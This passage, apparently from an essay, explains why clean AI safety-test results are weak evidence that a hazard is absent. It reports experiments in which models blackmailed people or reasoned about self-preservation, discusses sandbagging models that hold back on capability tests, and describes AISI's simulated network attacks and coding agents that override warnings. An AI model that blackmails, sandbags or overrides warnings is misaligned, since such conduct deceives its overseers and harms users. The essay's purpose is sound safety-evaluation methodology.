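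The review by Uuk and colleagues, described earlier, helps separate these claims. It sorted 19 studies under eight properties, including self-preservation. Some studies addressed several properties, giving 25 study-property pairs. The reviewers rated each pair's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, a matter for caution, or insufficient. They rated external validity as a matter for caution in 24 pairs and insufficient in the other.

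Three raters judged that Anthropic's experiments had reasonable construct validity for agency, meaning the ability to plan and act independently, but urged caution in treating them as evidence of self-preservation. Models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the company rather than about their own survival. For strategic deception, each rater gave the experiments' construct validity a different grade.

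The review rates loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The review gives six of the eight properties the same label. It rates autonomous replication "speculative" because the studies conflicted, and situational awareness (a model's ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances) "weakly implausible".

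These grades are uncertain. One standard measure put agreement between the raters at only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, although a measure designed for lopsided ratings gave 0.67. The review's search for studies also ended in August 2025. Still, the pattern fits the argument here. Poor external validity doesn't undermine the narrow claim that a model blackmailed someone in a test, but it is a serious problem for estimating how often that would happen outside a test.

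### A missing skill can rule out a harm

Evaluators can sometimes use an artificial test to argue that a model cannot do something. If a harm requires a certain skill, and the model lacks that skill even under strong elicitation, then the model cannot cause the harm by itself. The skill test can be simple and does not have to simulate the harm. For example, a basic handwriting test is enough to show that someone who cannot write by hand cannot forge a handwritten will themselves.

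*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches a "Scheming Inability" argument, and researchers at Google DeepMind have built a safety case on the same idea. A model cannot cause a harm in any situation where doing so requires an ability it lacks, so evaluators don't need to recreate each situation or determine whether the model would want to cause the harm.

A model that fails one essential part of a task cannot do the whole task, but a model that passes every part may still be unable to put them together. Studies of autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running, illustrate both points. Uuk and colleagues count a set of tests by Black and colleagues as evidence against the ability, because models fell short on relevant subtasks. Pan and colleagues reported positive results but did not demonstrate the full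 process.

The argument has two premises, and the harm is within the model's reach only if at least one of them is false. So

P(harm within reach) ≤ P(the step is not necessary) + P(the model has the skill despite failing).

If an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the harm could happen without the skill, and a 10% chance that the test missed the skill, the probability that the harm could happen is at most 15%. That limit would help in deciding what to test next, but it would not satisfy a developer who needs to be 99% sure that the harm can't happen.

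People tend to underestimate the first of these probabilities. A harm may require a step that the model doesn't have to perform itself. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money in a computer attack by building on the progress of a different model that had attacked the same system earlier. A person can also supply the missing step, or buy a tool that performs it. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it can't perform a step must therefore specify what help the model could have. Barnett and Thiergart's worry about routes that no human would think of also applies here.

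The second probability depends on whether the test is harder than the step it represents. One example is "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the spring of 2026. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

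A test can also be too hard because evaluators limit the model's effort. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models succeed more often when they can use more tokens, the fragments of text that they read and write. AISI normally caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, but not at the sixth. Without the cap, it succeeded on every attempt at the sixth too. An evaluator who concluded from the capped result that the model lacked a skill would have been wrong, and could make the same mistake about a model that holds back on purpose.

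None of this helps the coding agent's developer much, since the agent can delete files. But a missing permission can rule out a hazard just as a missing skill can. If the developer denies the agent every command that deletes data, a simple check of permissions may be more convincing than the 520 tasks. The developer would still need to check the first premise carefully, because an agent that cannot delete a file may still be able to overwrite it.

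### Tests that are easier or harder than reality

Evaluators often know whether a test is easier or harder than the real task, even when they cannot say by how much. A model that fails an easier test would probably fail the real task too, but one that passes might still fail the real task. If the test is harder, a model that passes would probably succeed at the real task, but one that fails might still succeed.

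| | The model fails | The model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Test easier than reality | It would probably fail in reality | Unclear |
| Test harder than reality | Unclear | It would probably succeed in reality |

Let *q* be the chance of success in the test and *p* the chance in reality. If the test is easier than reality, *p* ≤ *q*, so evidence that *q* is low is also evidence that *p* is low. If *q* is high, *p* could still be anywhere from 0 to *q*. If the test is harder, *p* ≥ *q*, and only a high *q* is informative about *p*. This reasoning doesn't require an estimate of the gap between *p* and *q*, but it does require being right about which is larger.

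AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The simulation is easier than a real attack in several known ways. The model starts with access to the network, and the network contains vulnerabilities for it to find. AISI notes that there are no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the same gaps.

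Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs of the simulation and never reached the end. Because the simulation lacks defences, this is better evidence of a limit than the same result on a guarded network would be. A model that can't finish without opposition is unlikely to do better against a security team. Still, ten failures offer only modest reassurance, because a model that finished one attempt in five would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

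Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The missing defences had made Claude Opus 4.6's failure more convincing, but they put this result in the ambiguous corner of the table because they made success harder to interpret.

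Within weeks, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Claude Opus 4.6's failures were not evidence that either model would fail. AISI points out that results can change even between versions of a single model, so a developer that updates its model without renaming it cannot assume that the new version would still fail.

How reassuring a test is also depends on how hard the testers tried. AISI gave each run 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. A real attacker could pay for more, since AISI estimates that one such run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, which would not deter a serious criminal. The simulation's defences are easier than those in reality, but its budget may be tighter, so it is unclear whether the test overstates or understates the danger. The result supports the narrower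 claim that Claude Opus 4.6, working alone with those tools and that budget, could not reliably complete an attack of this kind.

"Working alone" is an important part of that claim. AISI cautions that a record of completed steps does not show why a model stalled. The model may have lacked the technical skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to carry out a long plan. If planning was the problem, the model could get much further if a person broke the job into pieces.

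Once models regularly complete an easy test, their results can no longer reassure anyone. AISI plans simulations with monitoring and active defences, and RAND also recommends testing against active defenders. If a simulated network were better protected than most businesses, a model that broke into it could probably attack ordinary businesses too. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might still succeed against most victims, whose defences would be weaker.

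For propensities, the direction of bias is much harder to establish. Scenarios that push a model towards harm should overstate how often it would cause harm, so good behaviour in them should be reassuring. Anthropic's researchers gave one reason to expect this overstatement when they noted that real situations offer more alternatives. But according to Uuk and colleagues, the researchers also noted that the artificial setting might have made their figures too low. And if developers have since trained their models to refuse the published scenarios, as *Narration-of-Thought* suggests, the same scenarios may now understate the hazard.

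The coding agent's developer could try to apply this reasoning by making its 520 tasks more tempting than real jobs, with tighter deadlines and slower safe routes. The pressure would have to match real use to estimate the override rate, but it could be greater to set an upper limit on that rate. Finding no overrides would then be stronger evidence that they are rare in real use, provided that extra temptation makes them more likely. It might instead make the agent more careful, if the agent treats an obvious temptation as a trap.

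## How many clean trials would it take, even with a perfectly representative test?

Suppose each of the 520 tasks is drawn at random from customers' real work, the agent behaves exactly as it would for a customer, and no run affects any other. This ideal test would remove the guesswork about temptation and realism, leaving only sampling error. The agent may still override warnings at some low rate and happen not to do so in these 520 runs.

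### The rule of three

If the agent overrides each warning with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A large *p* makes a clean result very unlikely, so the developer can reject every value of *p* for which that chance falls below some level, usually 5%. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that survives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

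The approximation works because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their endoscopic operations had no deaths or even no complications.

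For 520 clean runs, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher than that, all 520 runs would come out clean less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the developer knew before the test.

Even a very large test may be too small to rule out daily overrides in a popular product. A developer with 100,000 clean trials could claim an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 on the override rate. If customers then ran 10 million sessions a day, with one warning in each, that limit would still allow about 300 overrides a day. The true number might be zero, but the test could not show that. To lower the limit to one override a day, the developer would need 30 million clean trials, equal to three days of sessions from all its customers.

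The limit is also easy to misuse in later calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that adopting 95% limits out of caution may backfire when analysts use those limits to make decisions. For example, if the developer had begun by treating every override rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate after 520 clean runs would be 1 in 522, or 0.19%. Using 0.57% instead would triple the estimate of expected damage from release. The paper favors starting from what analysts know about the hazard and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision.

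Adding limits together exaggerates the risk further, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also describes. If the developer tests for ten hazards, with 520 separate clean runs for each, adding the ten limits gives 5.7%. But the chance that all ten tests come out clean is about e^(−520 × total rate), so the 95% limit on the total rate is only about 0.58%.

### Passing by luck

An agent that overrides 1 warning in 1,000 has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing all 520 tasks. A developer that certified every agent with a clean result would therefore certify most agents with that fault. This probability of false certification depends heavily on how common the hazard is.

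The likelihood ratio of a clean result depends on this too. For Kaur's comparison between a dangerous agent and one with half its override rate, the ratio is

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company, and its harm rates are assumptions. But the figures below follow from the two formulas, so anyone can recompute them.

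| Dangerous override rate | Chance of passing 520 runs | Clean runs needed to cut that chance below 5% | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean runs, against half the rate | Clean runs needed for a ratio of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 0.07 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 0.77 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 0.97 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 0.997 | 921,028 |

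A clean result is strong evidence against a common hazard. An agent that overrides 1 warning in 100 would do so about five times in 520 runs on average, so seeing no overrides cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 14. Even one override would favour the safer agent, because one is well short of five. If the dangerous agent overrides only 1 warning in 10,000, both agents would nearly always pass, so a clean result leaves the odds almost unchanged. A single override would nearly double them.

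Kaur concludes that critics go too far when they dismiss safety benchmarks as close to worthless. Seven of the paper's eight suites have the 299 items needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the hazard occurs in 1 of 100 trials, but none has the 2,995 needed when it occurs in 1 of 1,000. This comparison ignores what the items test, and one of the suites measures needless refusals rather than hazards.

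Ruling out a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many clean trials. Developers of safety-critical machines faced this problem long before anyone tested language models.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to verify such a requirement by testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A typical target at NASA was a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours.

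A system that just meets the stricter target on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

Driverless cars have a less demanding safety target but present the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (the rule of three again, with 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths,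 so the same test for injuries would take only a few million miles.

Those figures assume a perfect record. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale.

The limit also depends on the confidence required. Kalra and Paddock report that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for individual components. At that level, the coding agent's 520 clean runs would support a limit of 0.13%, compared with 0.88% at 99% confidence. A developer that advertises a limit without the confidence level is therefore making an incomplete claim.

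AI developers have an advantage over NASA because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, for little more than the cost of computing, and don't have to wait for a flight to finish. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the 2,995 runs in the table look feasible. Thirty million would be much harder, because each run needs its own realistic job and a person or program to judge the outcome. Butler and Finelli similarly point out that checking a program's answers can take much longer than running it.

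A test plan that requires a perfect record is also fragile. One override in 520 runs would raise the 95% limit from 0.57% to about 0.9%. If the developer then patched the agent, the earlier runs would have tested a different agent, so the count would have to start again.

Software engineers tried to avoid starting again by using reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how much it has improved as programmers fixed bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the model, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing, because by then the program would almost never fail.

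The alternative is to use evidence from outside the test. In a post to the System Safety mailing list headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor describes how he and his colleagues later revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem. They thought it unrealistic to judge a car only by its accident-free miles, since nobody would build one without many precautions, so they asked how much those miles add to developers' existing confidence. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove, and that confidence after the driving depended heavily on confidence before it.

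### Forecasts from near misses

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so an agent that heeded a warning in one trial might have overridden it in another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to predict failures that a test is too small to include. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of, say, 1 in 1,000.

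Repeating each task can reveal overrides that a single pass would miss. Suppose ten of the 520 tasks each have a 5% chance of provoking an override and the rest have none. The average override rate is then about 1 in 1,000, and a single pass through the suite has a 60% chance of producing no overrides. If the developer ran every task 100 times, each of the ten would produce about five overrides.

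Jones and colleagues go further and extrapolate to queries that they have not tested. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small values. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries scoring above *s*) ≈ *a* × *s* + *b*

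This is a straight line, so Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to find the score that only one query in 10,000 or 100,000 should exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

The main experiments used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions to make the substance. The forecasts used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that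 fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which can be calculated directly from the model. To study useful instructions in any wording, Jones and colleagues had to sample many responses to each query, which took much more computation. Measuring the probability of an override by a coding agent would also require repeated sampling, because an override comes at the end of a long series of actions.

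The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They think the method could extend to deployments with billions of queries, but nobody could check that before release. The line depends on only ten points, so a different sample of queries can change it considerably.

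The assumption about the shape of the tail is harder to check. An agent might always override the warning in one unusual kind of job, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of its jobs, and never do so elsewhere. The 520 tasks would then have a 59% chance of including no jobs of that kind. If they included none, every task would have an elicitation probability of zero, and the developer could repeat the suite for years without seeing a near miss. The forecast doesn't help with this agent, so the developer has to rely on the rule of three.

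### When 520 runs are worth fewer

So far the 520 runs have been independent. Real suites often consist of variations on a smaller number of tasks, and an agent that heeds a warning in one variation will probably heed it in the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks in each family, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect.

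Related tasks make a clean result more likely to occur by chance. If the developer wrote 52 basic tasks and made ten versions of each, and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 520 runs are then equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. If the versions of each task always gave the same result, the suite would be equivalent to only 52 runs, with a limit of 5.6%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the formula is only an approximation, and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

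A clean run can't be used to estimate *ρ*, because nobody can tell from identical results whether overrides would have clustered. The developer has to estimate *ρ* from another system that sometimes fails, or assume a high value.

Evaluators can also confuse the share of prompts that can produce a bad response with the share of responses that are bad. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a language model that Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. From this, evaluators can estimate with 95% confidence that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts can produce a bad response. Users receive individual responses, though, and the card does not give the number of bad ones among the 1,640 sampled. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses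 were bad.

A test that could not detect overrides would also produce 520 clean runs. If the scoring program detects an override with probability *d*, it flags overrides at a rate of *d* × *p*, and the limit on the true rate *p* becomes about 3/(*n* × *d*). A program that misses half of all overrides therefore doubles the limit to about 1.15%.

The developer could measure *d* with a positive control. This would mean putting an agent that often overrides warnings through the suite, having people read the logs, and checking how many of the overrides the program caught. If it caught 20 out of 20, the same reasoning as before gives a 95% lower limit on *d* of 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. A handful of successes can therefore show that the program works, but not that it works nearly every time.

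Positive controls matter even more when testers try to provoke the hazard. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds against a dangerous system, and *q*₀ the chance that it appears to succeed against an acceptable one. Kaur shows that *n* failed attempts have a likelihood ratio of [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*. With illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.1, one failed attempt divides the odds of danger by nine. If *q*₀ is 0.85 instead, it cuts the odds by only a third, because attempts usually appear to succeed against acceptable systems too.

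Skilled attacks can therefore be far more efficient than a passive suite, but the developer has to know both probabilities. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build systems that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against those systems. In this calculation, an attempt means a whole campaign, so a tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt.

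Finally, a clean result is weaker evidence if the developer kept testing new versions until one passed. An agent that overrides 1 warning in 200 has only a 7% chance of getting through 520 runs without an override. If the developer tests ten versions with that same rate, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 54%. A version that passes is no safer than the others, so a release note that reports only its score would be badly misleading.

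The failed versions are evidence about the one that passed, particularly if all of them are snapshots from the same training run. Repairs also weaken the evidence. When a developer changes the agent until it stops failing certain tasks, the agent may have learned to handle little beyond those tasks. The tasks are then no longer a random sample of customers' jobs, even if they began as one. The developer can avoid this by setting aside fresh tasks and using them only once, after all changes are finished. Kaur would also have independent bodies hold such tasks under controlled access.

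### "No significant difference" is a different finding from "no effect"

Some claims that a hazard is absent compare two groups. For example, a developer may want to say that its model gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, meaning that novices with the model do no better than novices without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

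In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

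Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. If a press release reported this, many readers would take it to mean that the models did not help.

The trial was too small to show that. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models greatly reducing novices' success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

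Other results in the same trial point towards some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They call the benefit modest and warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since models and users' skill are both improving.

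In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume there is no effect and reject that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. A small trial rarely produces such data, so a developer could make a finding of "no significant difference" more likely by recruiting very few people. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing their intervals and saying plainly that the trial was underpowered.

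Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest effect that they would regard as unimportant. They then assume that the true effect lies outside this margin, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval falls inside it. A small trial tends to fail because its interval is wide, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that there is no important effect. For a hazard, usually only the upper end of the interval matters, because the concern is that a model might make weapons easier to build.

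The biology trial's main result would pass with a margin of 3 but fail with a margin of 2, because its interval ends at 2.62. Neither verdict would be very convincing now, since anyone choosing a margin already knows where the interval ends. A stricter margin would also require a much larger trial. If about 6% of people in each group succeeded, a trial would need roughly 1,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 1.5-fold increase, about fifteen times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

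## Why does showing absence need more realism than estimating capability?

Before release, a developer cannot draw test tasks at random from customers' real work, because most of that work has not happened yet. Suppose instead that its test suite matches 95% of real situations, in the right proportions, and contains nothing like the other 5%, and that the developer has run enough trials to make sampling error negligible.

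The developer first uses the suite to estimate how often the agent finishes its jobs, and measures a success rate of 60%. In the missing 5% of situations the agent might always fail or always succeed, so its true success rate lies between

0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 0% = 57%

and

0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 100% = 62%.

Few decisions depend on a difference of five percentage points in completion rate. A customer who would buy an agent that finishes 62% of its jobs would probably buy one that finishes 57%.

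The developer then uses the same suite to look for overridden warnings and measures a rate of zero. By the same arithmetic, the true rate lies between 0 and 5%. If each session contains one warning, the developer can't tell whether a million sessions would include no overrides or 50,000.

Both ranges are five percentage points wide, but the two claims allow very different amounts of error. The claim that the agent overrides fewer than 1 warning in 1,000 is false across 98% of its range. Unless the evaluator knows something about how the agent behaves in untested situations, they can show that a hazard's rate is below some limit only if the share of real use the suite leaves out is also below that limit. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the suite would have to cover more than 99.9% of real use, while 95% is enough to estimate the success rate to within three points.

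Showing absence needs more realism because the claim is more precise, not because it concerns harm. A capability estimate would need coverage of about 99.8% if it had to give the success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. People seldom need to know a success rate that precisely, but a claim that a rare and serious hazard is absent always requires that precision.

Poor coverage weakens a clean result much more than it weakens a failure. If the agent overrode 2% of warnings in the covered situations, it would override at least 1.9% of warnings in use, whatever it did in the uncovered ones. This asymmetry comes from coverage, and when trials do represent use, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. Kaur compares the two for 520 such trials, again testing a dangerous system against one with half its harm rate. When the dangerous system's harm rate is above about 1.3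 in 1,000, a clean result shifts the odds more than a single failure would. Below that rate, the failure shifts them more, and at 1 in 10,000 it provides about 26 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale.

### A limit for an unrepresentative test

Real suites also get the proportions wrong. In the earlier notation, situation *s* has a share *w(s)* of real use and *v(s)* of the test, and the chance of harm there is *p(s)*. Assume that the agent behaves the same way in a covered situation whether it meets it in the test or in use. Let *W* be the largest factor by which any covered situation is more common in use than in the test, so that *w(s)* ≤ *W* × *v(s)*. Let *d* be the share of real use that the test does not cover at all. Then

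rate in use = Σ *w(s)* × *p(s)* over covered situations + Σ *w(s)* × *p(s)* over uncovered situations

≤ *W* × Σ *v(s)* × *p(s)* + *d*

= *W* × (rate in the test) + *d*.

The covered part grows by at most a factor of *W*. The uncovered part adds at most *d*, because the chance of harm there cannot exceed 1.

The 520 clean runs gave an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate in the test. If *W* is 10 and *d* is 2%, the limit on the rate in use is 10 × 0.57% + 2%, or about 7.7%. More runs of the same kind would reduce only the first term, 10 × 0.57%.

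| Clean runs (*W* = 10) | Limit if *d* = 2% | Limit if *d* = 0.2% | Limit if *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 7.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| 5,200 | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 52,000 | 2.06% | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| 520,000 | 2.01% | 0.21% | 0.006% |

A developer that multiplied its suite by a thousand without covering anything new would still have to allow for 20,000 overrides per million warnings.

Nuclear engineers face a version of this problem. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, studied systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency. Engineers test these systems with simulated emergencies (5,000 for the Sizewell B power station in Britain), and the usual statistics assume that each kind of emergency is as common in the test as in the plant.

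In one of their examples, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of emergency, but only six involve the rarest kind. If the test proportions match those in use, the 95% limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If that kind actually makes up about 10% of emergencies, it is 51 times as common in use as in the test, and the limit rises to about 40 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests of that kind lowers the limit to about 2 in 1,000. Their method also implies that a kind of emergency with no tests adds its whole share of emergencies to the limit, as *d* does above.

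Where a developer adds tests therefore matters a great deal. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) describe how to guarantee a value of *W* by drawing part of the suite from the deployment distribution. If one task in ten is a random draw from real use, no real situation can be more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The coding agent's developer could draw on the jobs that customers gave to its previous agent, although those would not include jobs that customers attempt only because the new agent is better.

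Testing jobs in the wrong proportions can cause a more lasting error in an estimate than in an absence claim. Suppose half the test jobs are easy and half are hard, and the agent finishes 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Its measured success rate is 60%. If nine out of ten real jobs are hard, its success rate in use is 36%, and running more tests in the same proportions won't reveal the difference. But if the agent overrides no warnings in a very large number of jobs of both kinds, overrides are rare in any mixture of the two. An absence claim therefore depends mostly on including every kind of job, rather than on matching their real proportions as an estimate mostly does.

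### How large is the uncovered share?

Nobody can list every situation an agent will meet, but statisticians can estimate how much is missing from a list. The standard method, Good–Turing estimation, came out of the problem of counting species. If 30 of the 1,000 animals in a survey belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 30 in 1,000.

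Li and colleagues apply this idea to failures. They calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The limit stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough.

They used a language model to find failures in SWE-Chat, a collection of real coding sessions, sorted the failures into 538 kinds, and then applied the method. The chance of an unseen kind of failure started at about 15% and fell slowly. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10%. These failures include any concrete fault, not just destructive ones, so the figure is not an estimate of *d* for the coding agent. But it suggests that a few thousand sessions are far too few to reveal all the ways such agents go wrong.

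The answer also depends on how finely the evaluator divides up situations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a related method to estimate the share of use that falls in conditions with too few examples. With one fine division and a minimum of five examples, it puts that share at about 95%. A developer could lower both this figure and *d* by using broader categories, but that would require a stronger linking assumption. For example, if "database jobs" is a single category, one database task is enough to cover it, but the developer is then assuming that the agent treats all database jobs alike.

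### Why the hazard may be in the part nobody tested

The limit above assumes the worst case, in which the agent overrides every warning in every uncovered situation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. If the developer could show that the agent overrides at most one warning in ten in the uncovered situations, those situations would add 0.2% to the limit instead of 2%. But that evidence would have to come from outside the suite, and there are reasons to expect hazards to be more common in uncovered situations than in covered ones.

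One reason is that developers fix the failures they find. Li and colleagues observe that a known failure is often manageable because the developer can repair it or plan for it. After several rounds of repair, the agent's remaining faults will tend to be in situations that the suite never included, even if the faults were evenly spread at the start.

The people who write test tasks are also least likely to think of rare situations. The developer's staff may never think of a situation that arises in 1 of 10,000 sessions, but if customers run 10 million sessions a day, it will arise about a thousand times daily.

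The most harmful situations tend to involve unusual access or high stakes, which are hard to reproduce safely. For example, an agent can destroy a company's only backup if it has the company's credentials and access to the real backup. A responsible developer won't give an untested agent either, so the sandbox lacks the features that make the action serious. The developer can imitate them, but then has to argue that the agent would treat the imitation as it would the real thing.

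Adversaries make the problem worse because they choose which situations arise. An ordinary user meets a strange combination of instructions by accident, but an attacker who discovers that it makes the agent delete files will use it repeatedly. The attacker can therefore make *W* as large as they like. Evaluators also have little data on what attackers do. According to Kaur, no large public collection of real adversarial requests exists, and building one should come before expanding existing benchmarks.

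Even without an attacker, one customer's use of a product can differ sharply from the average. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow. Someone in a snowy region will drive in snow on nearly every trip. A product can therefore look safe when results are averaged over all customers and still be dangerous for a few of them.

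Srivastava also proves how inaccurate any estimate can be in such cases. Suppose that one kind of job makes up 1 in 10,000 test tasks but 5% of real work, and that the agent either always overrides warnings on that job or never does. A test of 520 tasks would have a 95% chance of including no such job. By Srivastava's formula, any method of estimating the harm rate from those tasks would be wrong by about 1.2 percentage points on average, in the worst case. The developer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including even one such job. The coverage limit doesn't help either, because *W* is 500, which puts the limit above 100%. The proof shows that the test couldn't reliably estimate such an agent's harm rate, but it doesn't show that any real agent behaves this way.

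### "Cannot" and "will not"

Tests of capability can need to be lifelike too, because "the model cannot do this" is also a claim of absence, and testers can get it wrong by leaving something out.

A claim about propensity concerns an average over situations, weighted by how often they arise. A claim about capability concerns the best result that anyone can get:

capability = the highest success rate over all the elicitation methods in the claim's range.

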